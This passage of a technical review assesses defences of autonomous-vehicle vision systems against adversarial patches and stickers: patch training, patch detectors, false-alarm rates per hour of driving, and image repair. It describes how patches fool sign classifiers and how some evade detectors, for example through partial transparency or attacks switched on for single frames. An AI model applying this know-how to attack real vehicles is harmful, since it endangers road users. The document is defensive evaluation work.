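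Even the best of these classifiers misclassifies a quarter of the images under changes that a person would hardly notice, and the task has only ten classes. Smaller networks do considerably worse. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that another 2026 method, using the same network design as TRADES, had a clean accuracy of 86.36% and a robust accuracy between 48.10% and 60.44%, depending on the attack. A robust accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the attack.

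All four lists that Bunzel analysed rank robustness to small changes spread over the whole image, so a high rank is evidence of robustness to stickers only if the first kind of robustness brings the second.

### Faint noise and patches in a linear classifier

A linear classifier is simple enough for the worst attack to be worked out by hand. In this illustrative example it looks at three pixels, x₁ = 0.8, x₂ = 0.6 and x₃ = 0.4, and computes the score

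s = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 0.9.

If s is above zero, the label is "stop". Here s = 1.6 − 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 0.5, so the label is "stop" with a margin of 0.5.

First, suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1. The most harmful change darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second, which gives (0.7, 0.7, 0.3). The score falls by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4, to 0.1, and the label is still "stop". No change within the limit lowers the score further, so the classifier is provably robust to noise this faint on this image.

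Now suppose the attacker can change only the first pixel, but to any value. Changing it from 0.8 to 0 lowers the score by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The new score is −1.1, so the label flips. Robustness to small perturbations therefore does not imply robustness to patches.

The two attacks depend on different properties of the weights. Faint noise can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 here. A patch on one pixel can lower it by that pixel's weight times the distance the pixel can move. If the same total weight of 4 were spread evenly over 40 pixels, with 0.1 on each, faint noise could still lower the score by 0.4, but a one-pixel patch could lower it by only 0.1. With 400 such pixels, faint noise could lower the score by up to 4 and the patch still by only 0.1, so the classifier would resist the patch but not the noise. To resist patches, a network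 has to avoid relying heavily on any one region, and training against faint noise does not directly train it to do this.

Wu and colleagues tested this on real networks. When every pixel was changed by up to 8 out of 255, their best sign classifier trained against faint changes was 86.76% accurate, compared with 24.65% for an undefended classifier. They then simulated Eykholt's stickers on 40 images of stop signs. The undefended classifier read 25% of them correctly, and the one trained against faint changes read only 42.5% correctly.

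In other tests, patches covered 5% of the image at random positions. Training against faint noise raised accuracy on these images from 75.87% to 86.93% for traffic signs but lowered it from 80.69% to 48.26% for photographs of faces. A developer who knows only how well the training works against faint noise cannot tell whether it will raise or lower accuracy on images with patches.

### Training on patched images

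To train against patches, developers keep the min-max objective but change A(x) so that the search looks for a harmful patch, choosing both its position and its pattern. Wu's team and two others developed the main versions between 2019 and 2021. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, used German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, used Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 pixel photographs. The table gives accuracy before and after patch training, for classifiers only.

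| Study | Images | Attack in the test | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 16 types of US sign | Simulated stickers on 40 stop signs | 98.7% → 92.5% | 25% → 90.5% |
| Rao and colleagues | 43 types of German sign | One square, 6.25% of the image | 97.3% → 97.6% | 1.2% → 89.6% |
| Rao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | One square, 6.25% of the image | 90.3% → 91.2% | 0% → 54.9% |
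| Metzen and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | One square, about 14% of the image | 55% → 59% | 2% → 53% |

These are large gains, much larger than those from training against faint noise on the same stickers. However, the results in the last column can't be used to rank the methods, because the attacks differ. Rao and colleagues designed a new patch for every image, which gives the attacker more freedom than one printed sticker that must work in many frames. Metzen and colleagues looked for one patch that worked on all images.

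#### Rectangular occlusion attacks

Wu and colleagues find a harmful position by sliding a plain grey rectangle across the image and noting where it raises the loss most. They then fix the rectangle there and use PGD to fill it with a harmful pattern. This saves a lot of time because PGD runs for only one position. A faster version uses the gradient to shortlist ten positions and tries only those. The rectangle that worked best on signs was 7 × 7 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, or just under 5% of its area.

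Training used a single rectangle, while the stickers in the test were a group of small rectangles in fixed positions. The classifier still read 90.5% of the signs correctly, so some of what it learned carried over to a different arrangement. Training on rectangles also helped against triangles and hearts. Tests with these different shapes and arrangements are better evidence than a test with the same rectangles.

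The 90.5% figure is uncertain. It represents about 36 of 40 signs classified correctly, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 97%. It is also the best result from several settings. Changing only the number of PGD steps in training moved the result between 79% and 90.5%, in no consistent direction. If the team chose the setting on the same 40 signs, a new set would probably give a lower figure. The team also added the stickers digitally. It argues that real stickers would be weaker because they have to work from many viewpoints, but it did not test any.

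The loss of 6 points on clean signs also matters because it affects every sign the car passes. If all wrong labels count equally, patch training avoids 65.5 errors per 100 signs with adversarial stickers and adds about 6 per 100 clean signs. It therefore reduces total errors only if more than about 9% of all signs carry such stickers, far more than on any ordinary road. This calculation somewhat understates the defence's value, because the classifier still read all 40 clean stop signs correctly and an attacker can choose the junction where a wrong label is most dangerous. But the developer still has to address the extra errors on other signs. The faster search gives a milder trade-off, with 95.8% accuracy on clean signs and 84% under the sticker attack.

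#### Location-optimised patches

Rao and colleagues optimise the patch's position as well as its pattern. After each PGD step, they try shifting the patch by two pixels, either in one random direction or in each of the four directions, and keep the shift if it raises the loss. Half of each training batch consists of clean images.

Patch position mattered a great deal on traffic signs. A classifier trained on patches in one fixed corner labelled 97% of images correctly when the test patch was in that corner, but only 6.1% when the patch could move. Training with patches at random positions raised accuracy on movable patches to 83.6%, and searching for harmful patch positions during training raised it to 89.6%. Training with pasted squares of random noise, which requires no attack, reached only 20.1%.

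Compared with keeping the patch in place, trying all four directions takes about five times as many forward passes through the network, and trying one direction takes twice as many. On traffic signs, trying one direction worked as well as trying all four. When the team gave every method the same number of passes, trying one random direction worked best on traffic signs, but on CIFAR-10 it was better to keep the patch in place and use the passes to improve its pattern. A developer therefore cannot assume that the best method for one set of images is the best for another.

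Clean accuracy did not fall in this study. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images are so unlike clean ones that learning one kind does not interfere with learning the other. They also kept the patch out of the central 10 × 10 pixels, because covering the centre noticeably reduced accuracy. Their result for German signs therefore does not cover a sticker in the middle of a sign, where an attacker could easily put one. Wu and colleagues allowed their rectangle anywhere, and a 7 × 7 square can hide a digit on a 32 × 32-pixel speed-limit sign. This may explain why their classifier lost clean accuracy.

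#### Meta adversarial training

A printed patch usually has to work on many images, so the strongest patch depends on all of them and on the network's current weights. Searching for it from scratch at every training step would take far too long. Metzen and colleagues instead keep a library of 1,000 patches and update it during training. At each step, the program draws five patches from the library and picks the one that causes the highest loss on the current image. It strengthens this patch with five search steps and trains the network on the result. It then moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the strengthened one, so the library keeps up with the network. Each stored patch is optimised towards its own wrong label, which stops them all from exploiting the same weakness.

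The team also trained an object detector for traffic lights in this way. A patch covering 0.45% of the full camera image reduced the undefended detector's mean average precision from 41 to 9 out of 100, and the patch-trained detector's from 41 to 38. The undefended detector still found 37% of real lights, down from 47%, so most of the damage came from detections of lights that did not exist (an appearing attack). This is the closest of these experiments to a driving task, but the patches were digital and no vehicle was involved.

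*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists meta adversarial training among defences against imperceptible attacks and gives its best performance as 59%. In Metzen's own results, 59% was the accuracy on clean images, and the lowest accuracy under the patch attacks was 53%. Anyone who uses a figure from a survey in a safety argument should check it against the original study.

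### Patches outside the training set

All these percentages are robust accuracies, so they apply to the attacks the testers tried. In several cases in these studies, a trained classifier did well against one kind of patch but failed against another that looked only slightly different.

The clearest example is the choice of starting pattern for the attacker's search. Metzen and colleagues tested an older defence, universal adversarial training, on patches of the same size. When the search started from random noise, the classifier got 41% of the images right, close to its 49% accuracy on clean images. When the search started from a piece of an ordinary photograph, accuracy fell to 9%. The new method had the same weakness if its library started from noise. Its accuracy was 56% against patches that started from noise but 26% against patches restricted to smooth patterns. Starting the library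 from pieces of photographs raised accuracy against the smooth patches to 53%. A developer who tested only with patches that started from noise would have seen no difference between the two versions of the new method.

An attacker who searches for longer can have a similar effect. Rao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on randomly placed patches, using 25 search steps for each patch. The classifier labelled 83% of the images correctly when the attacker also used 25 steps, but 43% when the attacker used 1,000 steps with the same patch size and placement rules. Training takes a lot of computation, so developers keep the search short, but an attacker who needs only one sticker can run it for days.

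Accuracy declines more gradually as patches get larger. Wu and colleagues took a sign classifier trained on patches covering about 5% of the image and tested it with larger patches at random positions. Its accuracy was 90.7% with patches covering 5% of the image, 88.4% at 10%, 72.3% at 20% and 58.7% at 25%. The undefended classifier got 22.5% at the largest size, so the training still helped against patches much larger than those it used. It helped much less against faint noise over the whole image. With pixel changes of up to 8 on the 255 scale, the best patch-trained classifiers reached 46.9%, compared with 86.76% for the classifier trained for that attack. Neither kind of training covers the visible whole-sign patterns that Morgulis and colleagues printed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues similarly conclude that each defence tends to work against particular attacks and that none covers them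 all.

The three patch-training studies are five to seven years old and tested traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet using images only 32 or 64 pixels wide, so their exact percentages are weak evidence about a current vehicle. But the cause of the failures remains, since a network still learns from whichever patches its developers' search produces. In 2026, Saxena and colleagues changed the training of their sign classifier so that a proof would cover more images, an approach that does not depend on a particular search.

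For the car approaching the stop sign, the threat model allows one square sticker, with any print, covering up to 2% of the crop. Suppose the developers train on squares of that size that all start from noise, then test on new squares from the same program. The classifier could pass even if a sticker made from a photograph would fool it, so passing would hardly support the claim that it resists any print. A more informative test uses a kind of patch that the developers deliberately left out of training, and searches for an effective patch for longer than they did in training. Passing that test would be some evidence that the classifier also resists patches it has not seen, but only those that resemble the ones in the test.

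## Detecting a patch in the camera image

A patch detector runs alongside the sign classifier and leaves it unchanged. It takes the camera image, or the outputs of the vehicle's other models for that image, and computes a score for how likely an attack is. If the score crosses a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Some detectors also locate the patch so that other software can erase it.

The detection rate is the share of attacked images that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that do. Both depend on the alarm threshold. A developer can catch almost every patch by making the detector very sensitive, but this also causes many false alarms, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

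### Regions with outsized influence on the label

A patch that works in any scene has to outweigh everything else in the image. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, turned this strength into a way of finding patches in the input of an image classifier. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph of a banana "toaster". SentiNet then works as follows:

1. It cuts the image into segments, runs the classifier on each, and keeps the two most confident labels other than "toaster". One of them may be "banana".
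2. It computes a heatmap of the regions that contributed most to "toaster" and removes those that also contributed to the other labels. The rest is the suspect region.
3. It pastes the suspect region onto 100 clean images and counts how many of them the classifier now labels "toaster".
4. It pastes a region of the same shape, filled with random noise, onto the same images and records the classifier's average confidence. A large region can change a label simply by covering the object, and this step shows how much covering alone matters.
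5. It raises an alarm if the suspect region changes many labels while the noise leaves confidence high. The threshold comes from clean images only, so the developer needs no examples of attacks.

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet by digitally pasting Brown and colleagues' toaster patch over about a quarter of each image. The patch fooled the classifier on 338 of 400 images, and SentiNet caught 333 of those (98.5%), with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. The team then filmed a banana with and without a printed patch. SentiNet caught the patch in 93.7% of 541 frames and raised false alarms on 9.8% of 610 clean frames. The false-alarm rate was roughly twice as high in the filmed test as in the digital one, and the miss rate was roughly four times as high.

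SentiNet's closest test to a driving task used 145 cropped images of stop signs with a yellow flower added to each. The flower triggered a backdoor, which the attacker had created by tampering with the model's training data. SentiNet caught 85% of the flowers that successfully triggered the backdoor and raised false alarms on 13.1% of the clean signs. The team attributed the weaker result to this model's coarser heatmaps, which tend to include parts of the image unrelated to the label.

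SentiNet took about 2.5 seconds per image, which Chou and colleagues considered potentially impractical for autonomous driving. In the stop-sign example, the sign is readable for 3 seconds, so 50 of the 60 readings would pass before SentiNet's first result arrived. Segmenting the image takes most of that time. Neural networks can do this in about 0.02 seconds, but Chou and colleagues rejected them because an attacker can manipulate the segments they produce.

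The team got patches covering more than 35% of the image below the alarm threshold by making them partly transparent, and these patches still fooled the classifier about 90% of the time. Patches that work only on particular images are a more serious gap for road signs, and the team left them as an open problem. A sticker designed for stop signs does not have to make the classifier label a photograph of a dog as a speed-limit sign, so step 3 might find nothing unusual about it.

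The team also designed patches to both fool the classifier and shrink the heatmap. With the best balance between the two goals, the patches did both in about 10% of attempts. That figure is an average over 40 patches, but an attacker would print only the best one.

### Detectors trained on known patches

Developers can also treat a patch as one more kind of object and train a model to find it. In *NAPGuard*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) retrained the object detector YOLOv5 to find a single class, "patch". The retrained detector takes a full image and returns a box and a confidence score for each suspected patch. The team focused mainly on natural-looking patches.

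Older methods often look for rough texture. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes one of them, LGS, which assumes that pixel values vary more sharply inside a patch than in a clean image. Natural-looking patches blend in better, so NAPGuard changes both how the patch detector learns and how it runs. During training, the program also uses a sharpened copy of every image. Sharpening adds fine detail everywhere, which makes the patch stand out less and forces the network to learn subtler cues. The training loss is

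(1 − α) · L_d + α · L_a + β · L_p,

where L_d is the usual detection loss on the original image, L_a is the same loss on the sharpened copy, and L_p measures how far the network's internal features differ between the two. The team set α to 0.4 and β to 10. When the trained detector runs, a filter first blurs regions rich in coarse, natural-looking content so that the fine detail of a patch is easier to find.

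The team tested NAPGuard on 9,266 images of people, using 25 different digitally added patches designed to hide people from object detectors. According to the supplement to *NAPGuard*, only seven of the patches appeared in training. NAPGuard reached an average precision of 92.24 out of 100 on the whole test set, compared with 76.84 for a plain retrained YOLOv5 and 5.71 for LGS. Almost all of the improvement over YOLOv5 came from the change in training, which reached 91.89 without the blurring.

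Performance on individual patches can again fall well below the average. The score averaged 91.00 for natural-looking patches but was 68.17 for one that started from a picture of a penguin. The choice of network also mattered. On YOLOv3 tiny, a very small model of the kind a vehicle computer might run, the method improved the score for natural-looking patches by only 2.61 points.

Readers cannot convert these scores into false alarms per hour because the team built the test set from patched images and reported no false-alarm rate on clean ones. The team also did not report a delay, and the test set included no traffic signs. The method assumes that the harmful part of a patch lies mostly in its fine detail, so it might miss smooth patches, which Zhu and colleagues found can be strong.

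#### Unseen patches and natural noise

*The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) mainly examines how well a patch detector works on patches it was not trained on. The detector labels a whole image "clean" or "patched". A pretrained network turns the image into a list of features, and a simple classifier, trained on clean images and images with a single patch design, uses them to choose the label. Kumar and Agarwal used ten patch designs, 4,000 clean photographs and 40,000 patched ones. They also added three kinds of random pixel noise, similar to camera noise, to the test images.

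The best combination was right about 99% of the time on patch designs from the training set. It computed the features with VGG16, an older convolutional network. On new designs, a vision transformer gave the best average accuracy, 79.9% on one set of photographs and 76.9% on the other. A developer who chose the detector by its results on known patches would have missed the one that did best on new designs. Kumar and Agarwal warn that the near-perfect scores can give a false sense of security.

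Noise lowered detection accuracy on new patches by another 5 to 6 points and also made the attacks stronger. For the classifier ResNet-18, the attack success rate rose from 46.11% with the patches alone to 78.31% with the most harmful kind of noise. Poor light makes camera images noisier, so a patch could be both more effective and harder to detect at night. However, the study added patches and noise digitally to general photographs, so the size of this effect on a road is unknown.

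Accuracy also doesn't determine the false-alarm rate. If a test contains equal numbers of clean and patched images, an accuracy of 79.9% could mean that the detector catches 59.8% of patches with no false alarms, which would be of some use in a car. The same accuracy could also mean that the detector catches every patch but raises false alarms on 40.2% of clean images, which would make it useless in a car.

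### Disagreement between perception tasks

A vehicle may run several models on the same frame, and an attack that fools one of them may affect another differently. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which marks the exact outline of each object. Two detections match if their boxes overlap by enough (for example 50%) and their labels agree. Let M be the number of matches, and N_det and N_seg the number of objects that each model reports. The consistency score C is the harmonic mean of M/N_det and M/N_seg, which simplifies to

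C = 2M / (N_det + N_seg).

If the object detector detects five objects, the segmentation model finds four, and three match, C is 6/9, or 0.67. The system raises an alarm when C falls below a threshold.

The team attacked 1,000 road images with PGD, changing pixels across the whole image by up to 16 out of 255. For each of 30 pairs of models, it reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a lower consistency score than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC was above 85% for every pair and 99.9% for the best ones. Surprisingly, the best pairs combined models with similar designs. An attack on one of these models also disturbed the other, but the two detected different false objects. The best pair processed 20 frames a second.

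The team did not report a false-alarm rate at any particular threshold, and an AUC does not provide one. In principle, a detector with an AUC of 99.9% could catch no attacks until its false-alarm rate reached 0.1%.

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the check and pushes the two models towards the same wrong answers. This raised the average consistency score to 0.52, compared with 0.91 on clean images and at most 0.10 when the attack targeted only one model. The AUC was still 0.95. Both models were almost useless under this attack, so the vehicle would depend entirely on the alarm.

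These figures are all for noise over the whole image, and a sticker on one sign is harder to detect with this score. Suppose a street scene contains ten objects and both models find all of them, so C is 1. If a sticker then makes the object detector miss the stop sign, C falls only to 18/19, or about 0.95, which is still above the 0.91 the team measured on clean images. A threshold strict enough to catch the missing sign would raise an alarm on many ordinary frames. Comparing the two models sign by sign would avoid this problem.

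The team tested one printed stop sign, designed to fool the object detector, by driving towards it from 50 metres away. The object detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found it, and the system logged an alarm. This shows that the check can work on a real road, but one sign is too few to estimate a detection rate.

Comparing the two models' outputs would miss a patch that causes the same error in both, and might miss one that fools only a separate sign classifier. If both models label every sign only as "traffic sign", they will agree even when the classifier misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

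### Injected camera signals

Some attackers interfere with the camera without changing the scene, so they use no printed patch. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for three attacks of this kind. The first uses sound waves to disturb the image stabiliser and blur the picture, the second uses electromagnetic interference to add coloured strips, and the third makes small digital changes to the image that cause object detectors to report objects that are not there.

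AD² takes the current and previous images from three cameras with overlapping views. One part of the network compares the three views, and another compares the current images with the previous ones. The output is "benign" or the name of one of the three attacks. After training on one route in the CARLA driving simulator, AD² correctly labelled all 4,450 test samples from another route, including 1,780 benign ones. It took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card.

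The perfect score applies to the same three attacks that Sahu and colleagues used in training. A method that does not learn from attacked images partly separated the blurred images from clean ones but did not separate the other two kinds. Sahu and colleagues state that their attackers did not know about the detector, so the results do not cover attackers who do. They argue that evading it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which may be true, but they did not test this.

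AD² offers little evidence about stickers. A sticker is a real object, so it appears in the right place in every camera and moves naturally from one frame to the next. Most of the inconsistencies that AD² checks for would therefore be absent.

### False alarms per hour of driving

The five studies measured different things, and only two of them reported a false-alarm rate.

| Study | Attack in the test | Detection result | False alarms on clean images | Delay or speed |
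|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | One printed patch beside a banana | 93.7% of frames | 9.8% of frames | About 2.5 s |
| *NAPGuard* | Digital patches on images of people | Average precision 92.24 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Kumar and Agarwal | Digital patches not used in training | Accuracy 76.9% and 79.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | Noise over the whole image | AUC up to 99.9% | Not reported | 20 frames a second |
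| Sahu and colleagues | Three injected signals in a simulator | 100% of samples | 0 of 1,780 | 0.16 ms |

At 20 frames a second, a camera produces 72,000 frames an hour. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would give 72 false alarms an hour, and SentiNet's rate of 9.8% would give about 7,000. A car that slowed down at every alarm would endanger the traffic behind it.

Most of these alarms would be false because patches are rare. Let b be the share of frames that contain a patch, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

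d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b)).

Suppose that one frame in a million contains a patch, and that the detector catches 95% of those and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest. A million frames then produce on average 0.95 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about one alarm in a thousand is real. Catching every patch would barely change that proportion. Lowering the false-alarm rate to one in a million would make about half of the alarms real, with one false alarm about every 14 hours at 20 frames per second.

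Checking only frames that contain a sign also cuts false alarms. If one frame in ten contains a sign, false alarms fall from 72 to about 7 an hour, and about one alarm in a hundred is real.

Demonstrating a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of driving. If a detector raises no false alarms on N independent clean frames, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/N. To show a rate below one in a million, testers need 3 million clean frames without a false alarm, or about 42 hours of video at 20 frames a second. For the 1,780 benign samples in the AD² test, the limit is 0.17%, or up to 121 false alarms an hour at the same frame rate.

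### Several alarms in a row

A developer can reduce responses to false alarms by having the car respond only after several alarms in a row, such as three. If errors in different frames were independent, the probability of three false alarms in a row would be 0.001³, or one in a billion. The car would respond to a false alarm about once in 14,000 hours of driving, and more than 99% of its responses would be to real patches. The detector would catch a patch in all three of any given three frames with probability 0.95³, or 86%, but a sign that is readable for 60 frames gives it many chances to do so. Waiting for the second and third alarms adds only 0.1 seconds.

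False alarms tend to occur in consecutive frames, because whatever caused one is usually still there a twentieth of a second later. An advertisement with a busy pattern, for example, may stay in view for several seconds. Suppose that after one false alarm, the next frame also produces one with probability 0.9. The overall rate is still 0.1%, so there are still 72 false alarms an hour, but they now come in about 7 runs averaging 10 frames each. Since 81% of these runs last at least three frames, requiring three consecutive detections removes only about a fifth of the incidents, and the car still responds about 6 times an hour.

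Missed patches can cluster in the same way. A detector with a 95% detection rate may miss a few frames on every approach, which does little harm. It may instead miss every frame on one approach in twenty, perhaps because of glare or an unusual patch, and then no rule about repeated alarms will help.

Chou and colleagues suggested a majority vote over ten frames, which gave the right result throughout their banana videos. But the clean video had only 610 frames, about half a minute at 20 frames a second, which is far too short to reveal infrequent false alarms. Even if errors were independent between frames, a false-alarm rate of 9.8% per frame would make the vote raise a false alarm about once an hour.

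An attacker who can switch the attack on and off can also exploit the rule. In the simulator, Sahu and colleagues blurred only every eleventh frame, or about two frames a second. The driving score of one system, Transfuser, still fell from 100 to 36. Such an attack would never cause two alarms in a row, even with a perfect detector. The rule is less risky for printed stickers, because an attacker cannot switch them off. Checks that follow a sign over time also use several frames, but they look for changes in its label or position.

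### Figures a detector must report

Before a patch detector's results can support a safety claim, its developer has to report:

1. The attacks in the test, including the size and type of the patches, whether they were printed, and which of them the developer left out of training.
2. The detection rate at the threshold the vehicle will use, for each type of patch as well as on average. The developer should also state whether the rate covers all patches or, as with SentiNet, only those that fooled the classifier.
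3. The false-alarm rate at that same threshold, measured on clean video from the operational design domain. It should come with the number of hours tested and a figure per hour of driving.
4. How errors cluster, meaning how long runs of false alarms last and how often the detector misses a patch for a whole approach.
5. The longest delay between the camera image and the alarm on the vehicle's own computer.
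6. The detection rate against an attacker who knows the detector and designs the patch to avoid it.

A detector proven to catch certain patches also needs some of these figures, because the proof does not show how often the detector raises false alarms on the road.

For the stop-sign example, a testable claim might be that the detector raises an alarm in time to brake on at least 95% of approaches to a sign with an allowed sticker, with at most one false response per 100 hours. To support the first part with 95% confidence, testers need 59 independent approaches without a miss. These should use different stickers, signs and light conditions, since 59 approaches to one sticker would be weak evidence of how well the detector handles others. Supporting the second part takes about 300 hours of ordinary driving without a false response.

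## Removing a patch and falling back to safe driving

After an alarm, the car can repair the image and read the sign again, or stop relying on the camera's reading and drive more cautiously. Researchers have tested repair mainly on still photographs. Most of the results below are for attackers who ignored the defence, and an attacker who plans for it does better.

### Smoothing and masking the suspect region

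Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, turned the search for rough texture into a repair method (LGS) that needs no training:

1. The program measures the gradient at every pixel, meaning how sharply brightness changes around it, and scales the results to run from 0 to 1.
2. It divides this gradient map into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels.
3. It sets the gradient to zero in every block with an average of 0.1 or less, so that only the busiest regions remain.
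4. It multiplies each pixel by 1 − λg, where g is the remaining gradient and λ sets the strength of the repair. If the factor is negative, it counts as zero.

Step 4 darkens pixels, despite the method's name. When λ = 2.3, a pixel with a gradient of 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and one with a gradient above 0.43 turns black.

On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, a patch covering 4% of the image reduced a classifier's accuracy from 75.61% to 0.78%. LGS raised it to 69.37% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 71.05%. With a weaker setting, λ = 1.5, accuracy was 72.72% on clean images but only 55.67% under attack. The patches were near the edge of the photograph, where they rarely covered the main object. *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2021) later tested LGS with λ = 2.3 on another classifier, using randomly placed patches that covered 5% to 7% of the image. Accuracy under attack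 was only 53.86%, and the false-positive rate on clean images was 12.14%.

LGS may work poorly on road signs. The letters and border of a stop sign are steep edges, so LGS might darken them along with the sticker, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe it in their survey as preserving the objects that matter for the label. None of these tests used road signs.

Jedi looks for regions with high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict. *SpaNN* (2025) describes an adapted version that also raises alarms. This version computes an entropy map, keeps the values above a threshold derived from clean images, and uses a small neural network to turn them into a more complete outline of the patch. It then fills the outlined region using the surrounding pixels and classifies both the original and the repaired image. If the labels differ, it reports an attack. Repairing a harmless busy region,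 such as foliage behind a sign, usually leaves the label unchanged, so it raises no alarm.

A trained network can replace these fixed rules. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) trains a segmentation network, which classifies each pixel, to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. The program enlarges the marked region by a few pixels, because the network sometimes misses the border, and fills it with the average colour of the training images. The classifier stays the same. With patches covering 2% of each ImageNet photograph, accuracy rose from 14.35% to 75.60%, while accuracy on photographs without patches fell only from 81.62% to 81.47%. Processing 50,000 images took 12 minutes on a desktop graphics card, compared with 8 for the classifier alone.

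*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) used a similar approach for object detectors and added a step that corrects errors in the outline. Suppose the patch is a square of 100 × 100 pixels and the network's outline is wrong at no more than 3,000 pixels (an illustrative limit). The program blacks out every 100 × 100 square that differs from the outline by 3,000 pixels or fewer. The real patch must be one of these squares, so the program is guaranteed to cover it. The guarantee does not hold if the network misses the patch completely, because the outline is then wrong at all 10,000 of the patch's pixels. It also requires the developer to know the patch's shape and possible sizes.

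On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, patches of this size cut a detector's mean average precision from 49.0 to 14.4. With the defence, the score was 45.0 on patched images and stayed at 49.0 on clean ones. In photographs of printed patches, the defence reduced the share of attacks that produced the attacker's chosen label from 7.97% to 2.17%. Few of those attacks worked even without a defence, so this is weaker evidence than the digital result.

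### Repainting the suspect region

Masking removes the patch but leaves a hole. Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman designed Jujutsu to fill the hole with plausible content:

1. The program computes which pixels influence the label most and draws a box around the most influential area. The box covers about 20% of the image.
2. It pastes the contents of the box into an unimportant area of two other images. If both now get the same label as the original image, it treats the box as suspect.
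3. An image generator repaints the box, using the rest of the picture as a guide.
4. The classifier labels the repainted image. If the label has not changed, the program treats the alarm as false and keeps the original label. Otherwise, it returns the new one.

Repainting gave the correct label for 77.47% of attacked ImageNet photographs, compared with 75.24% for masking alone. These figures are hard to compare with the classifier's clean accuracy of 74.17%, because Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman count an image as attacked only if the classifier labelled it correctly before the attack. Jujutsu changed the label of 1.74% of clean images. Repainting helped much more on photographs of celebrities' faces, where it raised the share named correctly from 48.12% to 64.56%.

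Like SentiNet's pasting test, step 2 can miss a sticker that works only on stop signs. A version without step 2, meant to cover attacks that aim for any wrong label, would be unusable in a car because its accuracy under attack was 55.15% and its false-positive rate on clean images rose to 44%.

DIFFender uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to find the patch and redraw the area it covers. A better generator makes the repair look more convincing, but the redrawn area is still a guess at what was under the patch.

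### Repair on embedded hardware

A car's computer is less powerful than a research workstation and must run many other programs. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair method that runs on the main processor while the graphics processor runs the classifier. The method cuts the image into overlapping windows 50 pixels wide and measures how closely each window's pixel values are related to those in neighbouring windows. An isolation forest, an algorithm that finds data points that are easy to separate from the rest, then picks out the most unusual windows. The method rebuilds those windows from only their strongest patterns, keeping 85% to 90% of the original information, which weakens the patch without blanking it out.

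The team tested the method against Brown and colleagues' toaster patch on a Jetson Orin, a small computer made for robots and vehicles. The ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy was 79.60% on clean images, 3.0% under attack and 67.95% after repair. The team describes the accuracy lost by running the method on clean images as minimal but does not include the figure in its tables. The figure matters because the published algorithm picks the most unusual windows in every image, even when the image has no patch. On a clean crop of a stop sign, it could pick windows that contain the lettering.

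The team's comparison with other defences should also be read with caution. The team lists Jujutsu at 60%, although Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman reported 77.47% for the same type of classifier. The 53.86% listed for LGS exactly matches the figure in the Jujutsu study, so the team probably took it from there rather than running a new test.

The next table compares running times with the 3 seconds during which the sign is readable in the stop-sign example. The last column assumes the computer repairs one image at a time.

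| Method | Computer | Time per image | Images in 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchZero, including the classifier | Desktop graphics card | 14 ms | All 60 |
| PatchBlock | Jetson Orin | 204 ms | 14 |
| PatchBlock | Jetson Orin Nano | 318 ms | 9 |
| Jujutsu, without repainting | Desktop graphics card | 346 ms | 8 |
| Jedi, as timed by the PatchBlock team | Probably Jetson Orin Nano | 1,133 ms | 2 |

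The PatchZero time is an average over a large set of images, so a single image could take longer. Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman estimate that a faster way of finding influential pixels would cut Jujutsu's time to about 6 ms, but they did not build that version.

The car cannot use all 3 seconds for reading because it also needs room to brake. If it approaches at 50 km/h, the sign becomes readable 42 metres away. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes 32 metres, so the car must start braking within about 0.7 seconds. In that time, PatchBlock on the smaller Jetson could repair two images, too few for a vote over five readings, and Jedi would not finish one. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 16 metres and leaves 1.8 seconds, but it gives drivers behind less time to react.

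### Missed patches and erased signs

Repair can fail because the program misses the patch, or because the patch or the repair hides the part of the sign that the classifier needs. Xu and colleagues ran a control that helps separate these causes by giving the program the exact position of each patch. Any remaining loss of accuracy therefore came from what the patch covered.

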